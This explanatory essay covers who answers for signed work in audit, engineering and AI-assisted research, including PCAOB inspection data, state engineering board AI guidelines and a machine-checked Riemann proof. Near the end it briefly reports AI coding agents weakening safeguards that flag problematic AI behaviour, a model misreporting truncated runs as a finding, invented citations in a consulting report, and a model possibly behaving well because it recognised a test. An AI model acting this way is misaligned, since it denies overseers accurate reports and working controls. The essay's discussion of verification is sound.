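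A penalty doesn't guarantee better work either. *Three essays on institutional conditions that enable audit quality* (2024), a dissertation from the University of Amsterdam, examines a Dutch rule that allows audit firms to take back partners' pay. It finds that partners mainly reduced their own exposure to risk, with little evidence that audits improved. For example, a partner could avoid difficult clients, leaving those audits to someone else.

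### How often signed audits lacked support

PCAOB inspectors read the files behind some of the audit opinions that firms have signed. If they believe that a firm didn't have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed, they record a serious deficiency, which the PCAOB lists in Part I.A of its reports. They found such deficiencies in 46% of the audits they inspected across all firms in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). The regulator's staff reported in October 2026 that quality had improved again across a broad range of firms in 2025 (Bramwell, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, 2026).

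The four largest firms do better than the rest. Their combined deficiency rate was 26% in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* gives the 2025 rates as 5% for both Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% for PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13% for KPMG. Inspectors still found serious deficiencies in about a third of the audits they examined at the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton.

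These percentages don't describe all audits, because inspectors choose most cases for their apparent risk and read only the parts of each audit that seem most likely to contain problems. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) shows that inspectors chose 48 of 64 audits by risk, 12 at random and 4 to study particular topics. All three deficient audits were among the 48, which suggests that the rate for Deloitte's ordinary audits was lower than 5%. In 2023, though, the rate was 21% both for audits chosen by risk (9 of 42) and for the others (3 of 14). The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to assume that an audit nobody thought risky was well done.

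Accounts can be correct even when the audit of them is deficient. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, the audit firms' trade body, notes that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. This is only partly reassuring, because the PCAOB warns that its inspectors often can't tell whether accounts are wrong. They see the auditor's file and the public reports but not the company's own records. For example, if the auditors never counted the stock in the warehouse, their file won't show that a third of it is missing.

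The latest figures are also in some doubt. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) calculates that, if earlier improvement had continued at the same pace, the four firms' rate for 2025 would have been between 14% and 17%. Chance alone would produce a drop as large as that from 20% to 8% about once in 14,000 times. The post suggests that the regulator has become more lenient. By then the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and the board can change inspectors' findings before publishing them. The four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, while the previous year's all had the same date, which might mean that some firms had challenged the findings.

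The post acknowledges that this is speculation, since the law keeps the process secret. The firms had already been improving for some time and may have continued to do so. But audit regulators elsewhere have seen the opposite trend. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that the regulators' international association found that the share of inspected audits of listed companies with at least one problem had been rising since 2022, and rose slightly again in 2025. Regulators define problems differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

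Whichever explanation is right, the signature can't have caused the recent fall, because American firms had to sign their opinions and name their partners on a public form in both 2023 and 2025. In 2023, inspectors still thought that nearly half of the opinions they examined lacked enough evidence.

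## What do engineers and auditors owe when AI has done the work?

Engineering boards and audit regulators wrote most of their signing rules for work done by junior staff, subcontractors and human specialists. Since 2024, several have explained how the rules apply when an AI system produces the draft. They agree that whoever signs is still responsible for the whole document. The ACEC Research Institute interviewed 21 engineers, clients, insurers, lawyers, software vendors and licensing officials for *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) and found the same view in every group. Regulators differ on what the signer must do before signing.

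### A report and a set of plans

In case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, NSPE's ethics board ruled on two pieces of AI-assisted work by an environmental engineer (listed as a new case in NSPE's *PE Matters*, September 2025). The engineer had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at a site they had observed for over a year. They were technically strong but unsure of their writing, and the mentor who used to check their drafts had just retired. They gave the client's information to an AI program, which drafted the report. For the plans, they used an AI drafting tool that was new to the market and that they had never tried.

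The engineer compared the report's key facts with journal articles, searched online to make sure the AI hadn't copied its wording, changed some phrases, and sealed the result as a draft. They only skimmed the plans and adjusted a few things to suit the site. The client thought the report read as if two people had written it but was otherwise satisfied with it. The client also found that the plans had inconsistent dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

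The ethics board found the use of AI for the report partly ethical. The engineer knew the subject and had checked the text much as they would have checked an intern's draft. But they had uploaded the client's private information without permission, which the board considered equivalent to making it public, and the report lacked citations to technical sources. (The board described the software as open-source. Engineers can run open-source software on their own computers without sending the data to anyone, so the board may have been thinking of a public website.)

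The board ruled that using the tool for the plans was acceptable, but that the engineer acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the plans. It said technical work by AI needs at least as much scrutiny as work by people.

The ruling on disclosure is less clear. The board concluded that the engineer had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, as with other design software. Yet in its discussion, the board wrote that AI had "fundamentally shaped" both documents and that this warranted disclosure under the ethics code's rule about crediting engineering work. It advised engineers to "consider" disclosure when AI plays a significant role. The rule about credit seems a poor basis for disclosure, since an AI program doesn't need recognition. A better reason is that people and AI tend to make different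 mistakes, and it helps the client to know which kind to look for.

### Did the review make the difference?

The ethics board quoted NSPE's definition of responsible charge, which requires the engineer to be involved from the start, not just to review the work at the end. But an AI program wrote the first draft of the report, and the board accepted that the engineer had control over it largely because of the review that followed.

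The engineer knew the site, gathered the information and refined the prompts, so they were arguably involved from the beginning. But they also knew the site and supplied the information when they made the plans. The main difference in the board's account is how carefully they read each result.

Another possible explanation is that plans contain more engineering decisions than a report does. Leaving out a safety feature is an engineering decision even when an AI tool does it, and NSPE wants a person to make or supervise such decisions. This would justify a stricter rule for plans, but the board didn't give it as a reason. It criticised the engineer for the cursory review, which suggests that a thorough review might have made the plans acceptable too.

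The ethics board's position is therefore similar to that of the Missouri court that let Bruce Bird seal an architect's drawings after checking them. The board went further in one respect, because the court still required direct supervision of unlicensed staff, and an AI program has no licence.

The board itself compares the AI to an intern. An engineer should give it guidelines and constraints, challenge what it recommends, and accept the result only after understanding it. This involves the engineer at the start and the end, but provides less guidance for the work in between, when an AI system might consider and reject ten designs in a minute without anyone seeing why.

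### From Texas to North Carolina

Texas has the least demanding of three official answers. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (November 2024) described AI as a tool like other software. Under the opinion, engineers should review AI output for completeness, accuracy and consistency with accepted engineering principles, protect clients' data, and avoid using AI for work they aren't already competent to do. The board decided not to develop a new opinion because it thought its existing rules were adequate.

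In Position Statement 6.10, adopted in 2025, NCEES asked for more than Texas does. The statement accompanies the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' letter to licence holders, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). Under the statement, engineers must perform "independent checks" before anyone uses the output, and should clearly document the methods, data sources and assumptions behind it. Reading a beam calculation and finding it sensible would probably satisfy Texas, but an independent check would mean calculating the beam's strength separately, perhaps with other software.

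The requirement to document methods is harder to apply to AI. When an engineer writes down how they chose a beam, the note usually describes what they did. An AI system can write an equally clear explanation that has little to do with how it produced the design. The explanation is still useful if someone can test its reasoning, but it is weak evidence of how the AI worked.

North Carolina's board, NCBELS, went furthest. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, approved in July 2025, require an engineer to be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". Engineers must also verify the data they give the AI and keep records of its inputs, its outputs and how they validated the outputs.

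| Body | What the engineer should do with AI's output | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Texas board, November 2024 | Review it | Advice about existing rules, which are binding |
| NCEES, 2025 | Check it independently and document the methods | A recommendation that binds no engineer unless a state adopts it |
| North Carolina board, July 2025 | Be able to reproduce it without AI | Guidelines about an existing rule, which is binding |

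Idaho's board shared the NCEES statement with its engineers because the board had noticed more AI-generated plans and analyses nationally, but it told them the statement was not part of the state's law or rules. NCEES wants state boards to write their own guidelines or rules.

North Carolina's rule on responsible charge binds every licence holder, according to NC Construction News' *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise “Responsible charge” have changed*. It requires knowledge and control of the work but doesn't mention being able to reproduce it. An engineer who could explain an AI's design in detail, but could not have produced it alone, might satisfy the rule and fail the guidelines. To discipline that engineer, the board would presumably have to argue that they lacked the knowledge or control the rule requires. The guidelines indicate how the board is likely to read its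 own rule. Because the engineer has the burden of proving responsible charge, many will treat the guidelines as binding.

Boards also have to decide what to ask when someone complains. Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, suggests in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that investigators ask not only whether an engineer used AI, but also whether it was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly under professional oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility. She also advises firms to use AI for scheduling and other office work before using it for anything that needs a seal. Her questions are sensible, but an investigator would still need a standard like one of the three above to decide how much oversight was enough.

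### Testing the North Carolina standard

The North Carolina standard makes it harder for engineers to use AI for work they don't understand. Engineers faced a similar temptation before AI, when the seller of a CD-ROM told them they could design a highway by clicking on a window, even if they had never designed one. NSPE's ethics board ruled that offering design services that way would be unethical. Texas and NCEES also tell engineers to stay within their competence, and North Carolina adds a practical test of whether they have.

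An engineer who could do the work alone knows what to look for in someone else's version. The outside reviewers of the Florida bridge missed the errors at a joint partly because nobody had told them to check every joint. An experienced designer of such bridges would have been more likely to start with the joints. An engineer who can work without the AI can also finish the project if the AI company withdraws or changes its program halfway through.

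But an engineer who can reproduce a design may still not check it. The ethics board thought the engineer in case 24-2 had the skill to design the groundwater system, yet the engineer didn't notice that safety features were missing. North Carolina partly addresses this by also requiring regular review and validation of AI's output.

The standard causes trouble when AI does something the engineer can check but could not have done. Suppose an AI system compares 10,000 layouts for the steel frame of a warehouse and finds one that uses 12% less steel. An engineer with ordinary structural software needs two hours to check one layout, so repeating the search would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. If "the output" means the chosen layout and its supporting calculations, the engineer can reproduce it and may seal the design. If it also includes the finding that no other layout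 was better, the engineer can't reproduce it, and the guidelines would forbid the engineer from sealing a frame they had fully verified. The engineer could avoid this problem by not promising that the frame was the best of the 10,000.

The harder case is a design that the engineer could not have produced from the same starting information, even though they can calculate every load in it. A strict reading, under which engineers could seal only what they could have produced themselves, would keep such designs off the market however safe they were, and clients would pay for more steel than they needed. As AI improves, more of its useful work will be of this kind. Mathematicians already have a similar problem with AI-found proofs. A computer can check some of those proofs line by line, but no program can check a whole building against everything that might happen to it.

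North Carolina is also stricter with AI than with people. An engineer who delegates to a colleague does not have to be able to do all the work alone. There are reasons for the difference: the colleague may have a licence to lose, can explain what they remember doing, and will probably admit to being unsure if asked. These reasons matter less when an AI has a long record of solving the same kind of problem correctly.

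The NCEES standard fits the warehouse better, because it requires the engineer to check the design without depending on the AI, but not to match the AI's search. Its weakness is that an engineer can check only for errors they know might occur. A reasonable compromise would require the signer to be able to produce an adequate design for the same purpose without AI, and to check the AI's design independently. That would preserve most of the knowledge North Carolina wants to protect and still allow the lighter frame.

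### Software in American audits

Auditors could never have met a standard like North Carolina's, because an audit partner signs for pension figures that only an actuary could calculate. The PCAOB has so far concentrated on the evidence that software produces. Its *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) covers "technology-assisted analysis", in which auditors use software to examine a company's electronic records, sometimes every transaction in an account instead of a sample. The amendments became binding when the SEC approved them and, according to the PCAOB, apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so most companies' first audits under them will finish in early 2027.

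Suppose software checks a retailer's 10 million sales and flags 3,000 as unusual. The amendments specify what auditors must consider when they investigate flagged items, so a team can't treat the sales as tested just because software has processed them all. If the team uses one analysis both to identify risks and to prove that the sales took place, the analysis must achieve both purposes. A program that finds unusual customers helps identify risks, but it doesn't show that anyone received the goods.

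Auditors must also evaluate whether outside information is reliable when it reaches them electronically through the company. A bank statement is good evidence partly because the bank wrote it. If the finance department forwards it as a file, someone could have edited it first, and even perfect software would then analyse the wrong numbers.

The amendments don't specifically address AI or how a firm decides that a tool is good enough to use. They also don't create a separate duty for the engagement partner, who remains responsible for the team's work under the ordinary rules on supervision. According to Fieldguide, which sells software to auditors, the PCAOB had issued no standard or staff guidance specific to AI by mid-2026. In November 2025, PCAOB board member Christina Ho said that the PCAOB had fallen behind and that firms needed clear principles for validating and documenting AI (Bloomberg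 Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). In May 2026, many respondents to the PCAOB's request for views on its priorities put AI near the top (Bloomberg Law, *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*, 2026).

### The British guidance

Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has written much more about AI. Its first guidance, *AI in audit* (2025), covers what firms should record. The firm should keep a central file on what each tool does, how the firm tested it and when teams may use it. The audit team should record why the tool suited the company being audited, which version it used, and what data or prompts it entered. The guidance isn't binding, and the FRC will judge firms only against the underlying British standards.

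The FRC illustrates the guidance with an imaginary retailer whose auditors use AI to find suspicious entries in the accounts. The tool flags some entries because their values are unusual for their description and time of posting. The team finds that the values are correct, but the firm's method also requires it to understand why the tool flagged those entries. The team therefore checks the entries the tool used for comparison. These record genuine transactions but have the wrong descriptions, and the tool had flagged the correct entries instead.

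Auditors can't always learn exactly why an AI model flagged something. The FRC accepts approximate or after-the-fact explanations, as long as they show which features of an entry probably mattered. For the retailer, that was enough to lead the team to the mistake.

In March 2026 the FRC followed this with its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which covers systems that write text or carry out several steps on their own. The FRC called it the first such guidance from any audit regulator and said it was not a response to known failures (FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026)). The guidance lets firms reduce human review if a tool performs well in tests and staff know how to use it. Two hypothetical tools show how much firms can reduce it.

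One tool summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings to help the auditor concentrate on the important parts. The auditor still has to read the minutes, because the firm doubts that current models are consistent enough to replace that reading.

The other tool reads a company's sales contracts and gives each a risk score. Auditors then test the contracts with high scores. They check whether the overall result fits what they know about the company, but by default no person reviews how the tool classified each contract. If the tool wrongly gives a contract a low score, the audit team probably won't open it.

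Using AI to choose which contracts to test can still be better than choosing at random. Suppose a company has 2,000 contracts, 20 of which are recorded wrongly, and the auditors have time to test 100. If they choose at random, they will find one of the 20 on average. If they test the AI's top 100 and these include 14 of the 20, they will miss six but find far more than they would at random. Real auditors often choose risky contracts themselves, so the gain would be smaller. The FRC similarly reasons that a firm may accept more mistakes from a tool if the audit as a whole is then less likely to miss a material error.

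Random sampling misses contracts at random, but an AI tool that misreads one kind of refund clause may miss every contract that contains it, in every audit where the firm uses the tool. A dishonest client who learned of the weakness could exploit it. The tool in the FRC's example refers uncertain cases to a person, but the FRC warns that language models can give wrong answers in confident language. The main protection is therefore to test the tool on contracts with known answers, and the FRC wants the tests to include unusual and deliberately ambiguous contracts.

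Where people do review the output, the FRC says they need enough expertise to notice its faults and should watch for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. They may have to form their own view before comparing it with the tool's. But the guidance is mainly for the central teams that build and test the tools, and contains little about what a partner must personally do. In a factsheet, the FRC confirms that the firm and the engagement partner keep full responsibility for the quality of the audit. Mark Babington, an FRC director, made the same point to PQ Magazine in *New innovative FRC guidance on audit and AI*. In practice, a British partner who signs an audit opinion relies partly on tests by colleagues elsewhere in the firm, much as they rely on an actuary.

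North Carolina relies on the signer's own ability, while the FRC lets a firm rely partly on the tool's record. The FRC's approach suits repetitive work such as reading contracts, because a firm can test a tool on thousands of old contracts and count its errors. It is much less suited to designing an unusual bridge, because there are few similar bridges to test a tool on and the first serious error could kill someone. But an AI that sizes ordinary floor beams could build up a record, and an engineer might reasonably check its later work less closely.

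### Deloitte's invented references

A consulting case shows how little checking can take place when no such rule applies. In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The firm's report was an "independent assurance review", according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. It gave no opinion on anyone's accounts, though the name suggests an audit.

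An Australian government department published a 237-page report by Deloitte in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic papers that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte agreed to repay part of its AU$440,000 fee (Associated Press, *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report*, 2025). The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system, Azure OpenAI, and said the changes did not affect the findings or recommendations (Fortune, 2025).

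Deloitte's findings may still be right, since they could rest on other evidence, but a client who discovers that nobody opened the references has reason to wonder what else nobody checked. Finding the errors didn't require much skill. At three minutes per reference, one person can confirm in a day that 150 references exist. Checking whether each one supports the claim beside it takes longer and is more important. The engineer in case 24-2 compared the AI's facts with journal articles, which is more than Deloitte's reviewers apparently did.

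### Should AI developers need a licence?

All these rules apply to people who use AI. NSPE also believes that anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees an AI system with a direct impact on public safety should have to meet the same standards as a licensed engineer. It argues that a licence would ensure that these people are qualified and accountable.

*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025), a law review article, goes further and would require a licence to build any commercial AI product. Sharma blames AI's harms on engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. A licence would address both problems by requiring engineers to learn shared standards, which they could cite when a company wanted to cut corners. Being able to cite those standards resembles the power to refuse that a seal gives a structural engineer, and is probably the best argument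 for licensing.

Elizabeth Beckett, the president of NCEES, is more cautious about licensing new fields. Writing in the same issue of NCEES's newsletter as Cornett, she accepts that licensing should adapt where the public is at risk, but says this "does not mean licensing everything." She also thinks a state-based system might be a poor fit for national and global professions. She wasn't discussing AI developers, but this concern seems to apply to them, since software crosses state lines more easily than most products.

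Licensing AI developers would raise other difficulties. A licensing exam needs a fairly stable body of knowledge. To update its exam for nuclear engineers, NCEES surveys people in the field about what someone with four to six years of experience should know. In AI, much of what a developer learned six years ago is out of date. Companies could also move the work to places that don't require a licence, and the industrial exemption might cover many of those that stayed.

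It would also be hard to say who was in responsible charge of a general-purpose model. Hundreds of people may work on it, and none of them knows that a customer will one day use it to design a floor for a printing press, while the engineer designing the floor can find out about the press. NSPE's proposal therefore makes more sense for someone who installs AI to control a water plant than for the developers of the model inside it. At the plant, the danger is known and one person could plausibly understand the whole installation. NSPE's wording covers both groups as long as the system directly affects public safety, but it doesn't explain how direct the effect must be.

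## Can anyone answer for research they could not check unaided?

North Carolina's guidelines tell engineers to seal AI output only if they could reproduce it without AI. Researchers who followed the same rule might soon be able to sign little of their work, because AI systems now do so much of it.

### How much research AI already does

OpenAI gives much of its own research to coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents working without human help finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Part of the rise may be because researchers changed which tasks they hand over, not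 because the agents improved.

Success also depends heavily on the task. The rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems, but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers OpenAI's earlier figures from September, reports that agents did little high-level planning. People also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

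OpenAI said in September that its agents did three days' work for each day its human researchers worked (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). At that rate, a researcher who spent the whole day checking would have 20 minutes to check work that would have taken a person an hour.

Research done by AI models still needs checking. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports average scores of 82% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. A high score doesn't reduce the checking in proportion, because the reader doesn't know in advance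 which parts are wrong.

### The case for understanding the work

Engineers in responsible charge must be able to answer questions about the decisions in a design. The best reason to ask the same of researchers is that someone who understands an experiment can notice a mistake that nobody thought to put on a checklist.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe such a mistake in *We tried to automate Epoch*. In an earlier round of tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

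Suppose the models get 70% of questions right when they have room to finish. If the limit cuts off 22 of 100 runs and the report counts those as wrong, the score falls to about 55%. A reviewer who recalculated the score from the results would also get about 55%. Someone who had run this kind of experiment before would be more likely to ask why so many answers were blank.

A signer who understands the work is also useful to other people. If a colleague asks whether the result would hold at a higher limit, the signer can explain why it would or admit that nobody tried. A signer who has to pass every question to the AI gives the colleague nothing they couldn't get by asking the AI directly.

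Applied strictly, though, this standard would rule out a lot of research done without AI. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Each had to trust colleagues about the parts they didn't know.

### The case for relying on tests

An audit partner signs off on a pension figure that only an actuary could calculate, and a chief executive certifies internal controls instead of checking every transaction. A researcher could similarly sign off on an AI system's work because the system has a good record on that kind of task and someone has tested the work. This may even be safer than reading everything, because a tired person on the fortieth page of an analysis will miss errors that a good automated test would catch.

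However, the track record has to come from the same kind of task. OpenAI's agents have a fairly good track record at watching training runs, but that is little evidence of whether their code for running models is right.

It also matters whether someone would notice a failure. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1, the version before 5.2, usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Relying on the model carries little risk here because anyone can see that a chart is cluttered or mislabelled, whereas a wrong conclusion can look the same as a right one.

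Testing is harder for new research because nobody has the answers yet. An audit firm can try its software on old contracts that people have already classified. A laboratory can give an agent old experiments to repeat, or plant errors in a report and see whether an AI reviewer finds them. If the reviewer finds 18 of 20 planted errors, that is good evidence that it can catch errors of those kinds, but weaker evidence that it would catch a mistake nobody has made before.

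A second AI system is not necessarily an independent reviewer either. In Epoch's tests, models preferred their own output to better human work. Two copies of the same model might agree that an experiment is sound because both missed the same flaw.

### The case that the signer only takes the blame

Some philosophers and social scientists doubt that the person nominally in charge of an AI system can fairly answer for it. Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), started from the ordinary idea that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently.

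With a conventional machine, somebody usually meets that condition. The operator answers for misusing it, and the manufacturer answers for building it badly. But a machine that learns can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory, in ways neither can predict. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over some of what such machines do to deserve the blame for it. Society then has to give up the machines or accept a "responsibility gap".

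Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that the technology doesn't create this gap by itself. People choose how to design a system, when to release it and who will answer for it. They could also refuse to use any system that nobody is willing to answer for.

Another reply is that we can blame someone for what they couldn't control if it followed from an earlier decision they did control. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly, but we still blame them because they chose to drive. Similarly, a researcher who can't predict what an agent will write can still decide whether to publish it unread. This is a good reply when the researcher really has that choice.

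Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility takes several forms. We can ask someone to explain what happened or to make amends even if they don't deserve full blame. The law does this when it makes an innocent chief executive repay a bonus after someone else's misconduct.

These replies show that someone can be held responsible for AI's work, but they don't make the work easier to check. When a scientist promises to return a grant if an AI-written result proves false, the funder knows who will pay, but other scientists still don't know whether to believe the result.

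Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame even if that person had little control. She compared human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where the operators took much of the blame although a light on the control panel had misled them about a valve that was stuck open.

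One objection is that the nearest human is sometimes at fault. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The NTSB found that Vasquez had been distracted by her phone, and it also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. Blaming her for not watching the road was reasonable, even though the case looks like a crumple zone. But blaming her did not change a job that required people to watch a car drive itself for hours.

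A more practical objection is that companies can give the human more control. Unlike Elish's operators, Jack Gillum, who sealed the Hyatt Regency drawings, had enough control to reject the fabricator's plans, but he didn't use it.

Some researchers who sign AI's work will be in Gillum's position, and others will be much closer to the plant operators. A junior researcher might have to approve 20 agent-written reports by Friday, which leaves two hours for each even if they do nothing else all week. If they can hold back the five that look doubtful and the laboratory accepts the delay, the signature does some good. If the laboratory will publish all 20 anyway, the signature serves the purpose Elish describes, which is to put the blame on the person who signed.

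### Signing for 17 million lines

In November 2026 mathematicians certified a proof that none of them had read in full. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture, made in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line per second would take 118 forty-hour weeks.

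The volunteers and researchers who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared mathematics library, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" in the proof and explains why. According to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), they used four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier.

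A computer can check that a proof follows the rules of logic, but people still have to confirm that the proof establishes the intended statement and that the computer's answer can be trusted.

| What could have gone wrong | What people did about it |
|---|---|
| The theorem says something other than the Riemann hypothesis | Experts had already vetted a statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it |
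| The proof assumes something it shouldn't | A check of its assumptions found only Lean's three standard ones |
| The code is incomplete or broken | Dozens of people compiled it and reproduced the same file |
| The program that checks proofs has a bug | Several independently written programs checked the proof too |

The statement needed the most human judgement, because a small mistake in it could have made the proof worthless. For example, the hypothesis concerns all the points where the zeta function equals zero, except for some well-understood "trivial" ones. If the Lean version had mistakenly excluded every zero, it would have been true whether or not the hypothesis was, and Lean would have accepted a correct proof of it. The statement was already in Mathlib, so Alpöge couldn't tailor it to his proof.

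The assumptions matter because Lean lets users add their own, so someone could assume the Riemann hypothesis and then "prove" it in one line. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ruled this out for all five main theorems. He also found that the Mathlib files were identical to the official copies, so nobody had changed the Mathlib definitions that the proof uses.

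Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool made by Anthropic, whose AI had helped to find the proof. An auditor in that position would have an independence problem. That matters much less here, because anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the checks with software that Anthropic didn't write.

A rule that signers must be able to reproduce the work would have stopped these mathematicians from certifying a correct proof. They needed to understand only the proof's short statement and how the checking worked. Auditors similarly rely on evidence they didn't produce, although they test a sample, while Lean checks every step.

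They certified that the theorem is true. KIberblick pointed out at the time that nobody yet understood the proof, so nobody could say why the theorem is true or whether the same ideas would solve other problems. That may change, because a 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At a minute per line, one person could read it in about 32 forty-hour weeks.

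### Signing for an algorithm someone else found

Three days after Alpöge released his proof, three computer scientists took responsibility for an AI's work in a more traditional way. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), by Song, Sanjeev Khanna and Aaron Putterman, solved a problem that had been open for decades.

If a company knows the price of a cable between each pair of towns, the minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that links all the towns. "Linear time" means that doubling the number of possible cables roughly doubles the work of finding the tree. "Deterministic" means that the method makes no random choices, unlike an earlier linear-time algorithm.

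In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Scott Aaronson quotes the researchers' statement that the main ideas behind their result were "entirely generated by AI". They described their part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result.

Testing alone couldn't have replaced that work. Running the algorithm on a million networks and comparing its answers with those of an older method would expose many errors, but no number of tests can show that the running time stays linear for every possible network. That takes a proof, which someone or something has to check.

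Song and the other two researchers were in much the same position as Bruce Bird, the Missouri engineer who sealed an architect's plans. NSPE would object that they weren't in charge when the important decisions were made. But if they verified each step, it's hard to see what the public would have gained from their being in charge.

They also show why it matters whether a signer must be able to reproduce the work before seeing the AI's answer or only afterwards. Experts had failed to find such an algorithm for decades, so the three presumably couldn't have produced it before they saw the AI's version. After working through it, they should be able to reconstruct it on a blackboard. North Carolina's test only requires the signer to have learned from the AI's answer if it is applied afterwards, but applying it beforehand would rule out almost any important discovery.

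Simplifying a proof is good evidence of that learning, because removing a step safely requires knowing what the step was for, whereas anyone can say "I have reviewed this" without having done so. An AI could also do the simplifying, so readers still have to trust the researchers about who did it. A few questions at a seminar would probably settle any doubt.

### Why experiments are harder to sign for

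Lean can check whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but no program can do the same for most experiments, because an experiment's conclusion depends on whether it measured the right thing.

Suppose an agent tests whether a new AI model will try to switch off the software that monitors it. The agent writes 1,000 scenarios, runs the model in each and finds no attempts. If the scenarios were a random sample of real use, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%, since a higher rate would have produced an attempt at least 95% of the time. A rate below 0.3% could still mean up to 3,000 attempts in a million uses.

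The assumption about the sample is the bigger problem. The agent may have written 200 versions of each of five situations, or the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test. A computer can confirm that the code ran and that the report matches the logs. Whether the scenarios resemble real use is a matter of judgement, though a person who spent an afternoon reading 50 of them might well notice the repetition.

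GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment had the same weakness. The 22% of runs without an answer were real, and a program could have counted them correctly, but the model misinterpreted them.

A further difficulty in AI safety research is that the systems doing the work may be able to alter the checks on it. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to an incident report the company published in October 2026. A monitor that has stopped working can leave the same empty log as one watching a well-behaved system. A signer who relies on controls therefore needs to know that the agents couldn't change them.

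Mistakes in safety research can also stay hidden until someone relies on the result. If the 1,000 scenarios were too easy, the company may find out only after releasing the model. So a signer can reasonably leave the counting to tested software, but should understand the argument from the counts to the conclusion.

### Can signers keep the skill to check?

People who understand experiments usually learned by running them. A researcher may be suspicious of blank answers because they once wasted a week by setting a text limit too low. Someone who has only read agents' reports may never learn to check for them.

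Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the easier parts of a job and leave a person to supervise and take over when something unusual happens. The unusual cases need the most skill, but the person now gets less practice.

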